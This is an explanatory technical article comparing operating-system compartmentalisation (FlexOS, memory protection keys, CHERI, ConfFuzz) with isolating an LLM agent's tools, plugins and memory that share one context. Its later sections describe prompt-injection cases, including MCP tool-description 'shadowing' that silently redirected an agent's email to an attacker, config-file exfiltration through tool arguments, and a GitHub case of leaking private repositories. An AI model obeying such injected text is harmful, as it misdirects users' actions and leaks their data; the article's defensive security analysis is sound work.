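# Isolating an LLM agent's tools, plugins and memory when they share one context

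## What a software compartment is, and what an agent keeps in its context

Software compartmentalisation divides a program into parts, each with only the permissions its job requires, so that a bug or break-in in one part does not expose the rest. Web browsers, mail servers and some operating-system kernels work this way. An LLM agent is a newer kind of program that connects a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text, to outside tools, such as a mail account or a file store, and lets the model choose the next action. The model commonly bases that choice on a single sequence of text that contains tool descriptions, tool results and notes from earlier sessions, with nothing separating them.

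### Compartments and trust

Researchers have used the field's basic terms inconsistently, so *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) adopts one set to compare 211 research efforts and 61 deployed programs. A *subject* is a unit of computation, such as a machine instruction or a running thread. An *object* is a unit the system protects, such as a byte of memory or a network socket. A *permission* is an action that a subject may perform on an object, such as reading or writing. Subjects with identical permissions form a *protection domain*. Compartmentalising a program means defining a policy that splits it into two or more protection domains, called *compartments*, and enforcing that policy while the program runs.

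Enforcing the boundaries between compartments matters as much as dividing the code. Programmers routinely divide code into modules, but in an ordinary C program any function can write to any writable byte in the process's memory, so module boundaries work only if programmers choose to respect them.

Total separation would rarely be useful, because the parts of a program have to work together. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes "complete isolation", where neither information nor control can flow between compartments, from the protected subsystem, whose procedures other code may call only at designated entry points. Compartmentalised programs follow the second pattern. A *gate* is such an entry point together with the code that switches permissions and controls what crosses. According to Lefeuvre and colleagues, a gate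 must at least prevent jumps to arbitrary code on the other side, switch call stacks, and clear processor registers so that leftover values do not leak.

The trust model determines which parts of a program are protected from which others. A *sandbox* removes permissions from one untrusted part to protect everything else. For example, a browser has to decode images from strangers' websites, and if it confines the image library, a malformed image can at worst corrupt the library's own memory. A *safebox* restricts everything except one trusted part. A web server can keep its private encryption key in a small compartment that signs messages on request, so that the rest of the program cannot read the key. Under *mutual distrust*, neither side has permissions over the other. The disk and network drivers of a microkernel, an operating-system design that runs such services as separate components,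 can have this relationship. Mutual distrust comes closest to giving every part the least privilege it needs, but it also adds the most overhead because the system has to enforce the boundary against both sides.

All three models depend on a *trusted computing base*, the components that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. It includes the processor and the runtime code that manages the compartments. Depending on the design, it may also include the compiler, the kernel and some shared libraries.

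### Policy, abstraction, mechanism

Lefeuvre and colleagues divide compartmentalisation into three problems. The *policy* determines who may do what. The image library, for example, may read the compressed file and write to a buffer of pixels, but may access nothing else. The *abstraction* is what the programmer uses to create a compartment, call into it, return from it and pass it data. The *mechanism*, or isolation back end, stops forbidden accesses at run time. It may be the page tables that keep processes apart, protection keys that tag regions of memory, a virtual machine, or checks that a compiler inserts into the code. Some abstractions work with more than one mechanism, as in the research operating system FlexOS.

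Separating policy, abstraction and mechanism helps locate failures. A mechanism can work correctly and still enforce a bad policy, and a careful policy is of little use if the abstraction cannot express it. Few research projects address all three problems together, which Lefeuvre and colleagues give as one reason compartmentalisation remains rare. Of the 1,520 widely installed Debian Linux packages they examined, fewer than 56 had a compartmentalised design. In nearly all the deployed programs they examined, developers had divided the program by hand into at most two or three coarse domains.

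Dividing programs into compartments has improved their security. Compartments in OpenSSH, the standard remote-login program, confined flaws that would otherwise have let attackers run their own code. But researchers have also reported attacks on OpenSSH, Firefox and Chrome that went through the interfaces between compartments. Isolating an agent's tools, plugins and memory only as effectively as a program's libraries would therefore leave known weaknesses, most of them at these interfaces.

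### Confused deputies and noninterference

The characteristic failure at a gate is named after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from the timesharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave it a licence to write files there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open that file because the compiler had a licence to write in the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

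No permission check failed. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. A *confused deputy* is a component that has legitimate permissions and is tricked into using them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names but found no rule that would preserve all legitimate uses. He favoured using a *capability*, an unforgeable token that both designates an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

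Permissions describe single accesses, and a string of permitted accesses can still carry a secret or a corrupting influence from one end of a system to the other. *Noninterference* is a stronger property that covers such cases: changing one component's data cannot change what another component does or reveals. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it over the whole history of a system. Let *w* be any sequence of commands that the users of a machine have issued, and let P(*w*) be the same sequence after striking out every command from a group G. Then G does not interfere with user *u* if, for every possible *w*,

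output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after P(*w*).

In words, *u* can never tell whether G did anything. In their example, the commands for creating, writing and deleting a file do not interfere with *u*, so nobody's use of them can change what *u* finds there. If the file did not exist at the start, it will always appear to *u* not to exist. The definition does not assume that interference is transitive, so a policy may allow one component to affect a second and the second to affect a third, but forbid the first to affect the third directly. Systems with gates need this kind of rule.

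### One turn of an agent

The *harness* is the ordinary program around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools and stores the results. A *tool* is a function that the model can request. The model receives the tool's name, description and input format. A *plugin* is a third-party package that adds tools or instructions, often through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The *context* is the sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model receives for one run.

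In this example, a personal assistant has a mail tool, a cloud drive that holds private files, a long-term memory, and two plugins that quote ride fares. The plugins come from two fictional competitors, Larkcab and Hexride. The user asks the assistant to find the cheaper ride to the hotel in next week's booking and mail the price to a colleague.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the corresponding steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other harnesses differ mostly in the details. The harness combines a system prompt containing general instructions, descriptions of all available tools, any notes it retrieves from memory, and the user's message. From this context, the model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the request and the result to the context, and runs the model again on the longer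 text. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

| Run | Text new to the context | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, tool descriptions, memory notes, the user's request | A search of the drive for the hotel booking |
| 2 | The booking document | A fare request to Larkcab |
| 3 | Larkcab's quote | A fare request to Hexride |
| 4 | Hexride's quote | A message for the mail tool to send |
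| 5 | Confirmation from the mail tool | A closing answer to the user |

Nothing leaves the context between runs, so when the model composes the request to Hexride in the third run, its context includes a private document and a competitor's price. Bolin notes that Codex deliberately keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one. The service that runs the model can reuse its earlier computation only for an identical prefix, so an append-only context keeps the computation roughly proportional to the length of the conversation. Otherwise, it would grow with the square of the length. Removing one plugin's text before calling the next would force the service to repeat some of that computation. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

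Hexride's code runs on Hexride's server and receives only the arguments that the model wrote into the request, so it cannot inspect the context. The code may be in a good compartment, but it may not be, since the Codex sandbox covers the agent's own shell tool and Bolin says that MCP tools have to enforce their own guardrails. Even if it is, Hexride's description and results enter the context, where they can influence every later action, and the model can copy anything from the context into Hexride's arguments.

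### Why a context has no access checks

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the harness to a kernel, the tools to system calls and the context to a program's memory. They point out that programs chained in a shell script each keep their own memory and share only what they pass along. In the four open-source agents they examined (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), tools that run one after another share a single context, and they found no deliberate attempt to isolate the tools.

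A context is comparable to memory in what it stores, but a model doesn't use its context the way a program uses memory. When a program reads from memory, it issues an instruction with an address, and the processor can check that address against the program's permissions before it delivers the byte. The web page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces a set of classic design principles, including complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Page tables make this practical because each access is a separate event with a definite target.

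A language model issues no such instruction. Current models are built on the transformer, an architecture that, as Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* puts it, lets every token attend to every other, so that *n* tokens give rise to *n*² pairwise relationships. In a model that generates text, attention runs backwards only, from each token to itself and the ones before it. For the token at position *i*, a standard attention layer compares a vector *q*ᵢ with a vector *k*ⱼ for each position *j* up to *i*, and computes the weight

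*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all positions *m* up to *i*. The layer then adds up information from all those positions in proportion to the weights. An exponential is always greater than zero, so every token within reach contributes something, though often a negligible amount. The vectors come from the text and from what the model learned in training. No term in the formula stands for the owner of token *j* or for anyone's right to use it.

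The model therefore has no separate step in which it "opens" Larkcab's quote, and a harness has no point in the ordinary computation at which it could refuse permission. Harnesses do mark parts of the context with roles. Codex ranks these, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and assistant, but the rank indicates how much weight the model *should* give the content. The model's compliance is a tendency learned in training, whereas a page-table entry restricts a program however the program behaves.

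The mixing has effects even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that transcripts of its coding agent contained requests in which the system prompt, skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) and the user's wishes contradicted one another, e.g. over whether to write comments in the code. The model could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to deliberate more. The same article describes tools whose full definitions stay out of the context until the agent searches for them. The stated purpose is to save space, but the technique also shows that a harness controls what text goes into a context. The harness also controls whether the model's tool calls are carried out, but it can at most influence how the model processes the text and which calls it produces.

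### Prompt injection, and the question

*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. The source might be a web page, an incoming email, a tool's result or the tool's own description. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. According to its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, detection tools, special training and markers around untrusted data share a weakness because they impose from outside a division between instructions and data that the model itself lacks. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the agency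 thinks it very possible that no complete mitigation will ever exist.

The NCSC prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a description that closely fits the assistant. The model can use the mail account, the drive and both plugins on the user's authority, and it reads text from all of them. Unlike the model, Tymshare's compiler received the file name and the licence through different channels.

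If private files stay out of Hexride's requests only because the model behaves well, then the trusted computing base includes the model and its susceptibility to injected text. Pirch and colleagues instead treat the LLM as completely untrusted, which seems the right starting point for a boundary comparable to a processor's. The harness and the systems beneath it must then do all the enforcement.

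The trust models apply fairly easily to the assistant. The user would want each fare plugin in a sandbox, the private files in a safebox, and mutual distrust between Larkcab and Hexride, since either company could profit from seeing or altering the other's quote. The memory is harder to fit into these models because it has to serve every later session and any component might have contributed to it. Noninterference provides an exact test, which is whether removing everything that came from Larkcab from the history could change the request to Hexride. Since a model samples its output at random, the probability of every possible request must stay the same, which a shared context does not guarantee.

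The assistant also could not satisfy the property between all of its parts, because the user asked for a comparison and the final message has to depend on both quotes. The user needs a policy that permits that one flow and forbids the rest, enforced by a mechanism that does not rely on the model to comply. Can a developer isolate the mail, the files, the two plugins and the memory from one another in this sense as effectively as existing techniques isolate the libraries of an ordinary program?

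## How a library operating system separates its components

FlexOS is a research operating system whose users can put its libraries into compartments, and later rearrange the compartments, without rewriting the libraries. Its developers measured how much the boundaries between compartments reduce performance and stated what those boundaries depend on, so FlexOS offers a definite standard for judging the isolation of an agent's tools.

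In a conventional system, an application runs separately from the kernel and requests its services through system calls. A *library operating system* supplies the same services, such as networking, scheduling and file storage, as libraries. A developer links these libraries with one application into a single image, which often runs as a virtual machine. The application and services share one address space, so a request to the network stack is an ordinary function call. This makes these systems fast, but it also means a bug in the network stack can overwrite the application's data. Unikraft, the library operating system that FlexOS extends, has no strong protection between its libraries.

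Lefeuvre, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) built *FlexOS* on Unikraft because it already consists of small libraries with defined interfaces. They think dividing Linux to the same degree might take years. Operating-system designers usually decide at the start which parts to isolate and with what hardware, and changing this later requires major refactoring. With FlexOS, users decide when they build the system for a particular application. If researchers later find a flaw in one hardware mechanism, as happened with Meltdown, users can rebuild with another.

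The user writes the policy in a configuration file. This one, in FlexOS's format, separates the Redis database server from lwip, a network stack:

```
compartments:
  - app:
      mechanism: intel-mpk
      default: True
  - net:
      mechanism: intel-mpk
      hardening: [asan]
libraries:
  - libredis: app
  - lwip: net
```

The `mechanism` lines select the isolation back end, which here is Intel's memory protection keys. The `hardening` line adds run-time checks for memory errors only to the network compartment. Changing `net` to `app` in the last line and rebuilding would put both libraries back into one compartment.

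### One gate in the source, three kinds of call

FlexOS's source code marks each call from one library to another with a placeholder called an *abstract gate*. The build tools replace each gate with code that depends on the configuration. If both libraries are in the same compartment, the gate becomes an ordinary function call and adds no overhead. If protection keys separate them, it becomes a short sequence that switches the thread's permissions and then makes the call. If they are in different virtual machines, it becomes a remote procedure call, in which the caller leaves a request in shared memory and the other machine runs the function and returns the result.

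The tools insert most placeholders automatically by finding calls from one library to another. They cannot work out where a call through a function pointer leads, so for each function that such a call could reach, the programmer has to list the components that may call it. The tools replace the placeholders in the C source before compilation, so developers can inspect the result with ordinary file-comparison tools and the compiler can optimise it like any other code. For a simple Redis configuration, the tools change about 1,000 lines.

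### Protection keys and the full gate

*Memory protection keys* (MPK) divide one address space into up to 16 domains. The operating system assigns each page of memory a key number, which it stores in spare bits of the page's page-table entry. A processor register called PKRU holds the current thread's permissions for every key. On each access, the memory hardware checks the thread's permissions for the page's key and raises a fault if the thread lacks permission. Switching domains takes one register write, without changing page tables or calling a kernel.

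FlexOS assigns a key to each compartment. Its full gate takes seven steps to enter another compartment:

1. Save the caller's registers.
2. Clear the registers.
3. Load the function's arguments.
4. Save the caller's stack pointer.
5. Switch the thread's permissions by writing to PKRU.
6. Switch to the thread's stack in the new compartment.
7. Call the function.

When the function returns, the gate carries out these operations in reverse. Each thread has a separate stack in every compartment, and a registry in each compartment lets the gate find the right stack quickly. FlexOS also has a lighter gate that writes to PKRU and makes the call, but leaves the stack and the other registers shared. This gate is faster but exposes the caller's local variables.

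Protection keys have two weaknesses that FlexOS has to work around. First, any code in the process can write to PKRU, including code in a compartment that an attacker has taken over. FlexOS loads no code after the build, so its developers rely on analysing the finished program to rule out unauthorised writes. They also forbid memory that is both writable and executable, which stops an attacker from adding new instructions. Second, keys control reading and writing but not execution, so an attacker in one compartment can jump straight into another compartment's code without using a gate. The system then crashes if that code touches its own compartment's private data, because no gate has switched the permissions.

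### Private data and the shadow stack

All data that a library allocates is private by default. To share a variable with other libraries, the programmer marks it with the keyword `__shared` and names the group that may access it. This shared-data annotation can apply to a single byte. The build tools then choose a sharing method that suits the isolation back end.

With protection keys, each compartment has its own section for static data and its own heap, the region from which a program requests memory as it runs. The boot code protects the static data with the compartment's key. One of the 16 keys is needed for the memory that compartments share, so an image can have at most 15 compartments. If it has fewer, FlexOS can use the spare keys for memory that only some compartments share. The prototype, however, puts all shared heap data into a single heap that every compartment can reach, even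 data annotated as shared between only some of them.

Local variables are harder to share because they live on the stack, which is private. Earlier systems moved shared local variables to a shared heap. Allocating and freeing a block with a modern memory allocator typically takes 30 to 60 processor cycles on the fast path and up to thousands on the slow path, so sharing one variable could take as long as crossing between compartments.

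FlexOS uses a *data shadow stack* instead. It doubles the size of each stack and places the upper half in shared memory. Every local variable *x* then has a counterpart, or shadow, at a fixed distance:

address of the shadow of *x* = address of *x* + STACK_SIZE.

Before compilation, the tools replace each reference to a shared local variable with a reference to its shadow. The compiler reserves space for the shadow when it lays out the stack, so no allocator has to run. Lefeuvre and colleagues measured a constant 2 cycles to allocate one to three shared variables this way, compared with 100 to more than 300 on the heap. The shadows take extra memory, which came to 288 KB for a Redis instance with eight threads.

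### Virtual machines and the trusted base

FlexOS's other isolation back end builds one virtual machine per compartment. To call a function in another compartment, the gate writes a function pointer and the arguments into an agreed area of shared memory, which the other machines continually check. The machine that holds the function confirms that the pointer is a legal entry point, runs the function on a thread from a pool, and writes the return value back. It can check the pointer because all the images come from the same build, so every address is known in advance. Shared memory appears at the same address in every machine, so pointers into it stay valid between machines.

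With virtual machines, a compartment can run another's code only by sending a request, a limit that protection keys don't enforce. But each machine needs its own boot code, scheduler and memory manager, and each call between compartments takes longer.

Some components can bypass the isolation between compartments, however they are arranged. The memory manager can map any page into any compartment, and the scheduler can alter the saved registers of a sleeping thread. FlexOS's trusted computing base therefore includes both, along with the early boot code, the lowest level of interrupt handling and the isolation back end. These components total about 3,000 lines of code with protection keys and fewer with virtual machines. The trusted computing base also includes the processor and the compiler, but not the tools that rewrite the source, because the generated code contains compile-time checks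 that detect invalid transformations.

A compartment around the scheduler therefore protects the scheduler from a faulty application, but if an attacker controls the scheduler, the other compartments offer no protection.

### Porting an application

The tools insert most gates, so the manual work is mainly finding the data to share. Developers run the application on a test suite or benchmark until a forbidden memory access crashes it. They find the variable in the crash report, decide whether to annotate it as shared, and run the test again. Redis needed 16 shared variables and the web server Nginx needed 36. Among the system's own libraries, the network stack needed 23, the scheduler 5 and the time subsystem none. The time subsystem took ten minutes to port, while the file system and the network stack took two to five days each.

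A crash can also reveal that one library exposes internal state to another, in which case the developer may prefer to redesign the interface rather than share the variable. For example, FlexOS has a general file-system layer, vfscore, and a library called ramfs that keeps files in memory. The two depend so heavily on each other's state that a boundary between them would leave much of the critical data shared, slowing every file operation and adding little security. If they are placed in one compartment, they separate cleanly from everything else.

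This method also depends on the tests. In their survey of compartmentalisation research, Lefeuvre and colleagues point out that methods based on running a program find only the accesses that the chosen workload makes. A function that the tests never reach may lack a permission it needs, and the program will crash when a user first calls it. Methods that analyse the source without running it keep the program working, but may give its compartments more permissions than they use.

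### What the boundaries cost

Lefeuvre and colleagues built 80 configurations each of Redis and Nginx, all with protection keys and shadow stacks. They varied the number of compartments from one to three, moved the application, C library, scheduler and network stack between them, and switched hardening on or off for each component. Redis handled 1.2 million requests per second with no isolation or hardening, and 292,000 in the slowest configuration. This fourfold drop is not due to isolation alone, since the slowest configurations combine several compartments with heavy hardening.

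In configurations with two compartments and no hardening, isolating the network stack reduced Redis's throughput by 11%, while isolating the scheduler reduced it by more than 43%. Isolating the scheduler reduced Nginx's throughput by only 6%, because the slowdown depends on how often the program crosses the boundary between compartments.

| | Redis | Nginx |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput lost by isolating the scheduler | 43% | 6% |
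| Throughput lost by hardening the scheduler | 24% | 2% |
| Configurations with less than 20% overhead, of 80 | 2 | 9 |
| Configurations with less than 45% overhead, of 80 | 20 | 32 |

Once the network stack and the scheduler are both separated from Redis, separating them from each other changes throughput by only a few percentage points, because they do not call each other directly. The number of compartments is therefore a poor predictor of how much throughput is lost.

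The light protection-key gate is 80% faster than the full one and 7.6 times as fast as the virtual-machine gate, which takes about as long as a Linux system call on a kernel without the Meltdown fix. Programs can spend a smaller share of their time on crossings by doing more work per crossing. In a network test, throughput with protection keys came close to that of the unprotected system once each call transferred 128 bytes or more. The virtual-machine version needed at least 256 bytes per call to reach about 90% of the unprotected system's throughput.

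In a test of 5,000 separate insertions into an SQLite database, dividing the file system, the time subsystem and everything else into three protection-key compartments doubled FlexOS's running time. FlexOS was still 3.1 times as fast as a version on the microkernel seL4, and about ten times as fast as CubicleOS, an earlier system that also adds protection-key compartments to Unikraft. Much of the gap with CubicleOS comes from two features that have little to do with gate design. CubicleOS runs as an ordinary Linux process and makes a system call whenever it changes permissions, and it avoids annotations by waiting for a forbidden access and then granting it, which is slow. It is fairer to compare each system with its own unprotected baseline, against which CubicleOS slowed down by a factor of 2.4 and FlexOS by a factor of 2.

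### Choosing among configurations

*Partial safety ordering* ranks one configuration above another only when it has everything the other has and adds protection, such as hardening for one compartment. The configuration with the added protection is probably at least as safe. This assumes that safety tends to rise with the number of compartments, the separation of their data, the amount of hardening and the strength of the mechanism. Other pairs are left unranked because nobody can give each configuration an absolute safety score. For example, three compartments with protection keys might be safer or less safe than two virtual machines with hardening.

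The user provides a performance test and a minimum result *b*. Let *p*(*c*) be the measured performance of configuration *c*, and write *c* < *c*′ if *c*′ is safer by the rules above. The tool keeps the set

F = {*c* : *p*(*c*) ≥ *b*}

and returns each member of F for which no safer *c*′ is also in F. Configurations should get slower as they get safer, so once one falls below *b*, the tool can skip all the safer ones above it. For Redis, a floor of 500,000 requests per second reduced the 80 configurations to 5. The ordering cannot rank those five, and the user has to choose.

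Lefeuvre and colleagues also suggest changing configuration with demand, so that a server runs its safest version when load is low and drops defences as load rises. Their later survey gives a strong reason against this where attackers are involved, since attackers can wait for the weakest configuration or send enough traffic to trigger it. The system is therefore only as secure as that configuration.

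Another limitation is that the ordering gives credit for every added boundary, whether or not the code behind it checks what comes through.

### What still gets through

FlexOS's gates control where a call enters a compartment and which memory the called function can use, but they do not check whether the arguments make sense. FlexOS's developers explicitly assume that interfaces check their arguments and contain no confused deputies, which they consider reasonable for FlexOS's own core code. The assumption is doubtful for an existing application, because its programmers wrote the functions for callers they trusted.

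Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, tested the assumption with ConfFuzz, a fuzzer (a program that feeds malformed data to software to find crashes). ConfFuzz takes an ordinary program and a place where a developer might draw a boundary, such as the interface of an image library, and treats one side as hostile. While the program runs, ConfFuzz alters the arguments, return values and shared data that the hostile side controls. When the other side crashes, ConfFuzz checks whether the bug is new and repeats the run with fewer alterations to find the smallest set that still causes the crash.

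The researchers applied it to 25 applications and 36 interfaces, in 39 combinations. They recorded 15,371 crashes and traced them to 629 distinct vulnerabilities. All but 3 combinations had at least one vulnerability. In over 70% of the cases where a hostile component could make its victim read memory improperly, the hostile component could also choose the address.

The number of functions in an interface had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (|*r*| < 0.1). The complexity of the objects that crossed the interface mattered more. ConfFuzz found 71 vulnerabilities in the interface between the Apache web server and its Markdown module, which consists of a single function. Through that function, the server passes the module a structure with more than 75 fields, many of them pointers to further internal structures. Moving the boundary inward, to the Markdown library that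 the module uses, reduced the count by a factor of 5.5, although the library has more functions. Two of the interfaces without any vulnerabilities, one for writing XML and one for logging, only accept data and return nothing that could corrupt the caller.

The OpenSSL cryptography library shows that an interface can completely undo isolation. Several research projects have placed its secret keys in a safebox, with a narrow internal function that encrypts data on request. The caller gives this function the locations of the data and the key. A hostile caller can give the secret key's location as that of the data, supply its own key, and then decrypt the result to recover the secret key. The isolated code reads only memory that it has permission to read, just as Tymshare's compiler wrote only where its licence allowed. Fixing this requires redesigning the function to keep track of the valid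 keys and reject them as data.

Corrupted data can also cross more than one boundary. ConfFuzz tested the download tool curl by treating its library for the HTTP/2 web protocol as hostile. Curl passed a bad pointer and length from that library to the encryption library, which crashed even though the two libraries never communicate directly. Checking the data at the first boundary would stop this, but curl may lack the information to determine what is valid for the encryption library.

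These results show what happens when a developer adds a boundary to existing code and leaves the interface unchanged, as FlexOS's porting method permits, but FlexOS itself was not among the programs tested. The total of 629 may be too high, because most are potential vulnerabilities and the researchers worked out full attacks for only a few. It may also be too low, because ConfFuzz did not look for leaks of confidential data or for shared data that changes between a check and its use, and many test runs reached only part of an interface.

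Repairing such interfaces takes expertise. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (Hu, Sun and Olivier, 2026) aims to automate part of the work. Its system gives a language model the details of a crash that ConfFuzz found and specifies which compartment to distrust. The model writes a patch, and ConfFuzz attacks the program again, because a partial repair is easy to mistake for a complete one. For example, a check for a null pointer still lets through a pointer to some other invalid address. So far the system has been validated on one sample vulnerability.

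### Newer hardware and successors

Hardware can remove some of these problems. CHERI is a processor extension that implements capabilities, the unforgeable tokens Hardy favoured, as pointers with bounds and permissions. The hardware checks both each time the pointer is used. Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier (2023), in *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities*, ported FlexOS to Morello, an Arm chip with this extension, and tried two ways of sharing data.

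In the first design, the caller passes a capability that covers only the object it wants to share. The programmer has to rewrite pointers in the receiving code, so the method suits small functions. Isolating five functions in the cryptography library libsodium took less than two hours per function, and the overhead ranged from 0.1% to 12%. Overhead was highest when one encryption function was isolated alone, because it repeatedly calls a helper that was then on the other side of the boundary. Isolating all five functions put the helper on the same side and reduced the overhead.

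The second design gives two compartments a shared region of memory and keeps FlexOS's annotations. Applying it to SQLite's file system, a much larger component, took less than two days. But both compartments can access everything in the region at all times, and the design works only for pairs of compartments. SQLite's running time rose by 120%, partly because it calls the file system often.

On Morello, a small trusted *switcher* changes the permissions, whereas FlexOS's protection-key gate runs with the caller's authority. This extra step is partly why Morello's compartments are slightly slower than those with protection keys. Lefeuvre and colleagues argue in their survey that this comparison favors protection keys, because keys need additional measures to keep out an attacker, and measuring the switch between compartments doesn't include the overhead of those measures.

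Sartakov (2026), in *Complets*, also criticizes Intel's keys and Arm's first equivalent for letting code in a compartment change its own access rights. He notes that developers have mostly used such keys to contain faults rather than attackers. Arm's announced successor, POE2, stores permissions in tables that the kernel controls and decides each access partly by where the running code is located. But a caller allowed to enter a compartment can jump to any executable address in it, so Sartakov routes every crossing through trusted code of fewer than 100 instructions. He showed that the design works on a functional model of the processor, which can't measure how fast it would be.

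In *Akira*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to make FlexOS's flexibility available to more systems. They observe that FlexOS depends on Unikraft's division into small libraries. When they applied its approach to FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, they had to change 1,543 lines in 9 files to isolate a single queue function. They also object that FlexOS's users must assign each library to a compartment by hand. In Akira, developers state how much isolation each component needs and which mechanisms it can use. The tool then runs typical workloads, counts the calls between components, and puts those that call each other often in the same compartment if their requirements are compatible. It grouped the 11 components of a smartwatch's software into four compartments.

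Akira's Redis configurations ranged from 97,700 to 1,017,700 requests per second, a wider span than FlexOS's. The two systems were tested on different hardware, so their absolute figures are not comparable, and a wider span means more choice, not more speed. Akira reduces the work of drawing boundaries, but its merging rule is based on call rates and stated requirements and does not account for how well an interface withstands a hostile caller.

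### Why compartments remain rare

Most of these techniques have yet to reach everyday software. Of the deployed programs that Lefeuvre and colleagues surveyed, only Firefox had developers who used a research tool to help draw the boundaries between compartments. Academics or security specialists wrote 8 of the 13 classes of program in the sample. Other developers seldom use compartments, even in popular software, although OpenSSH and Firefox show that an established program can adopt them successfully.

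Old design choices make newer mechanisms harder to adopt. Nearly all the deployed programs use `fork()`, a Unix call that starts a new process with a copy of the parent's memory. The new process automatically has whatever data it needs, so the code never has to list what the compartments share. To move OpenSSH to protection keys, developers would have to identify that data and copy it explicitly. *μFork* (2025) instead supports `fork()` within a single-address-space operating system, the same kind as FlexOS.

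Recent research systems tend to use function-like calls and shared memory, which keep existing code almost unchanged. Deployed programs more often exchange messages, which are slower but easier to check. Most deployed programs are also designed to keep running when one part fails, but few research systems are. FlexOS, for example, protects the secrecy and integrity of each compartment's data but does not guarantee that the rest of the system will survive a crash in one compartment.

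## How one tool affects another through a shared context

Libraries in FlexOS affect one another through calls and shared memory, and a developer can find these interactions in the source code or in a crash report. Larkcab's and Hexride's servers don't call each other or share memory, but each company can influence the other's work, or learn about it, through the model.

A boundary between plugins has to cover several routes by which one can affect another. The harness loads tool descriptions into the context at start-up, adds tool results as they arrive, and loads files that no tool returned. A tool's name or input format can also give the model a reason to call a second tool. Some of these routes work even if the attacker's tool never runs, so approval prompts, sandboxes and activity logs, which mostly deal with tools that do run, can miss them. A component breaks *confidentiality* if it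 learns something it should not, *integrity* if it wrongly changes another component's data or behaviour, and *availability* if it stops another component from working.

### Descriptions read at start-up

Tool descriptions are usually in the context from the start, so a description can affect the model's behavior even if the model never calls that tool. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by Invariant Labs, a company that develops security tools for agents, demonstrates this with Cursor, an AI code editor. The company's researchers connected Cursor to a trusted MCP server with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. The description of the adding tool contained false instructions about how to use the email tool. When a user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent addressed the message to the attacker instead. It did not mention the change,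 which appeared only in the arguments of the email call. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*.

The mail server could not detect the attack because it received a well-formed request from a confused deputy, an agent with permission to send mail. A sandbox around the adding tool would not have helped, because the attack worked without that tool running. Removing the malicious description from the context would have changed the email's recipient, so the arrangement fails the noninterference test even though the attacker's server did nothing after start-up.

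In a related experiment, a tool's description led the agent to read a configuration file, which can hold credentials for other MCP servers, and pass its contents to the adding tool as an extra argument. The tool had to run this time, because the argument carried the data out. Cursor asked the user to approve the call but did not show the full arguments.

These demonstrations date from April 2025, used one harness and came without success rates. They show that one tool can affect another this way, but not how often the attack would work with a current model. Reading a tool's description before installing it gives limited protection, because the server can send a different one later (a *rug pull*). Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found 226 that declared their list of tools might change. A harness can detect a changed description by storing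 a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the approved one and comparing it with the current description's hash before each use.

### What the MCP specification keeps apart

MCP's designers intended to keep servers separate. *Architecture* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The *host*, the application that contains the harness, runs a separate client for each server. The full conversation stays with the host, which also controls any interaction between servers.

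This arrangement separates the connections, but the host also combines the text from all its clients, which is where shadowing happens. The adding tool's server did not need to see into the mail server or contact it. Its text entered the shared context and changed a request that the host then sent through the proper client. The specification makes the host responsible for enforcing boundaries, but *Architecture* gives no method for keeping one server's text from influencing a request to another. An earlier version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles and advises developers to build their own consent steps and access controls.

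The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat a tool's *annotations*, optional properties that describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A harness can ignore annotations and still use the tool, but it can't ignore the tool's description, a separate field that the model needs to read to choose a tool.

### Results that remain in the context

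The text in a tool's result often comes from someone other than the tool's developer. For example, a mail tool returns messages and a search tool returns web pages, both written by strangers. This text stays in the context, so it can change the arguments the agent later passes to other tools.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, describes a 2025 case involving GitHub. A coding assistant used one tool to read a malicious file in a public repository. The file's text led the assistant to extract data from private repositories with another tool. Sandboxes did not stop this because the assistant had permission for both actions.

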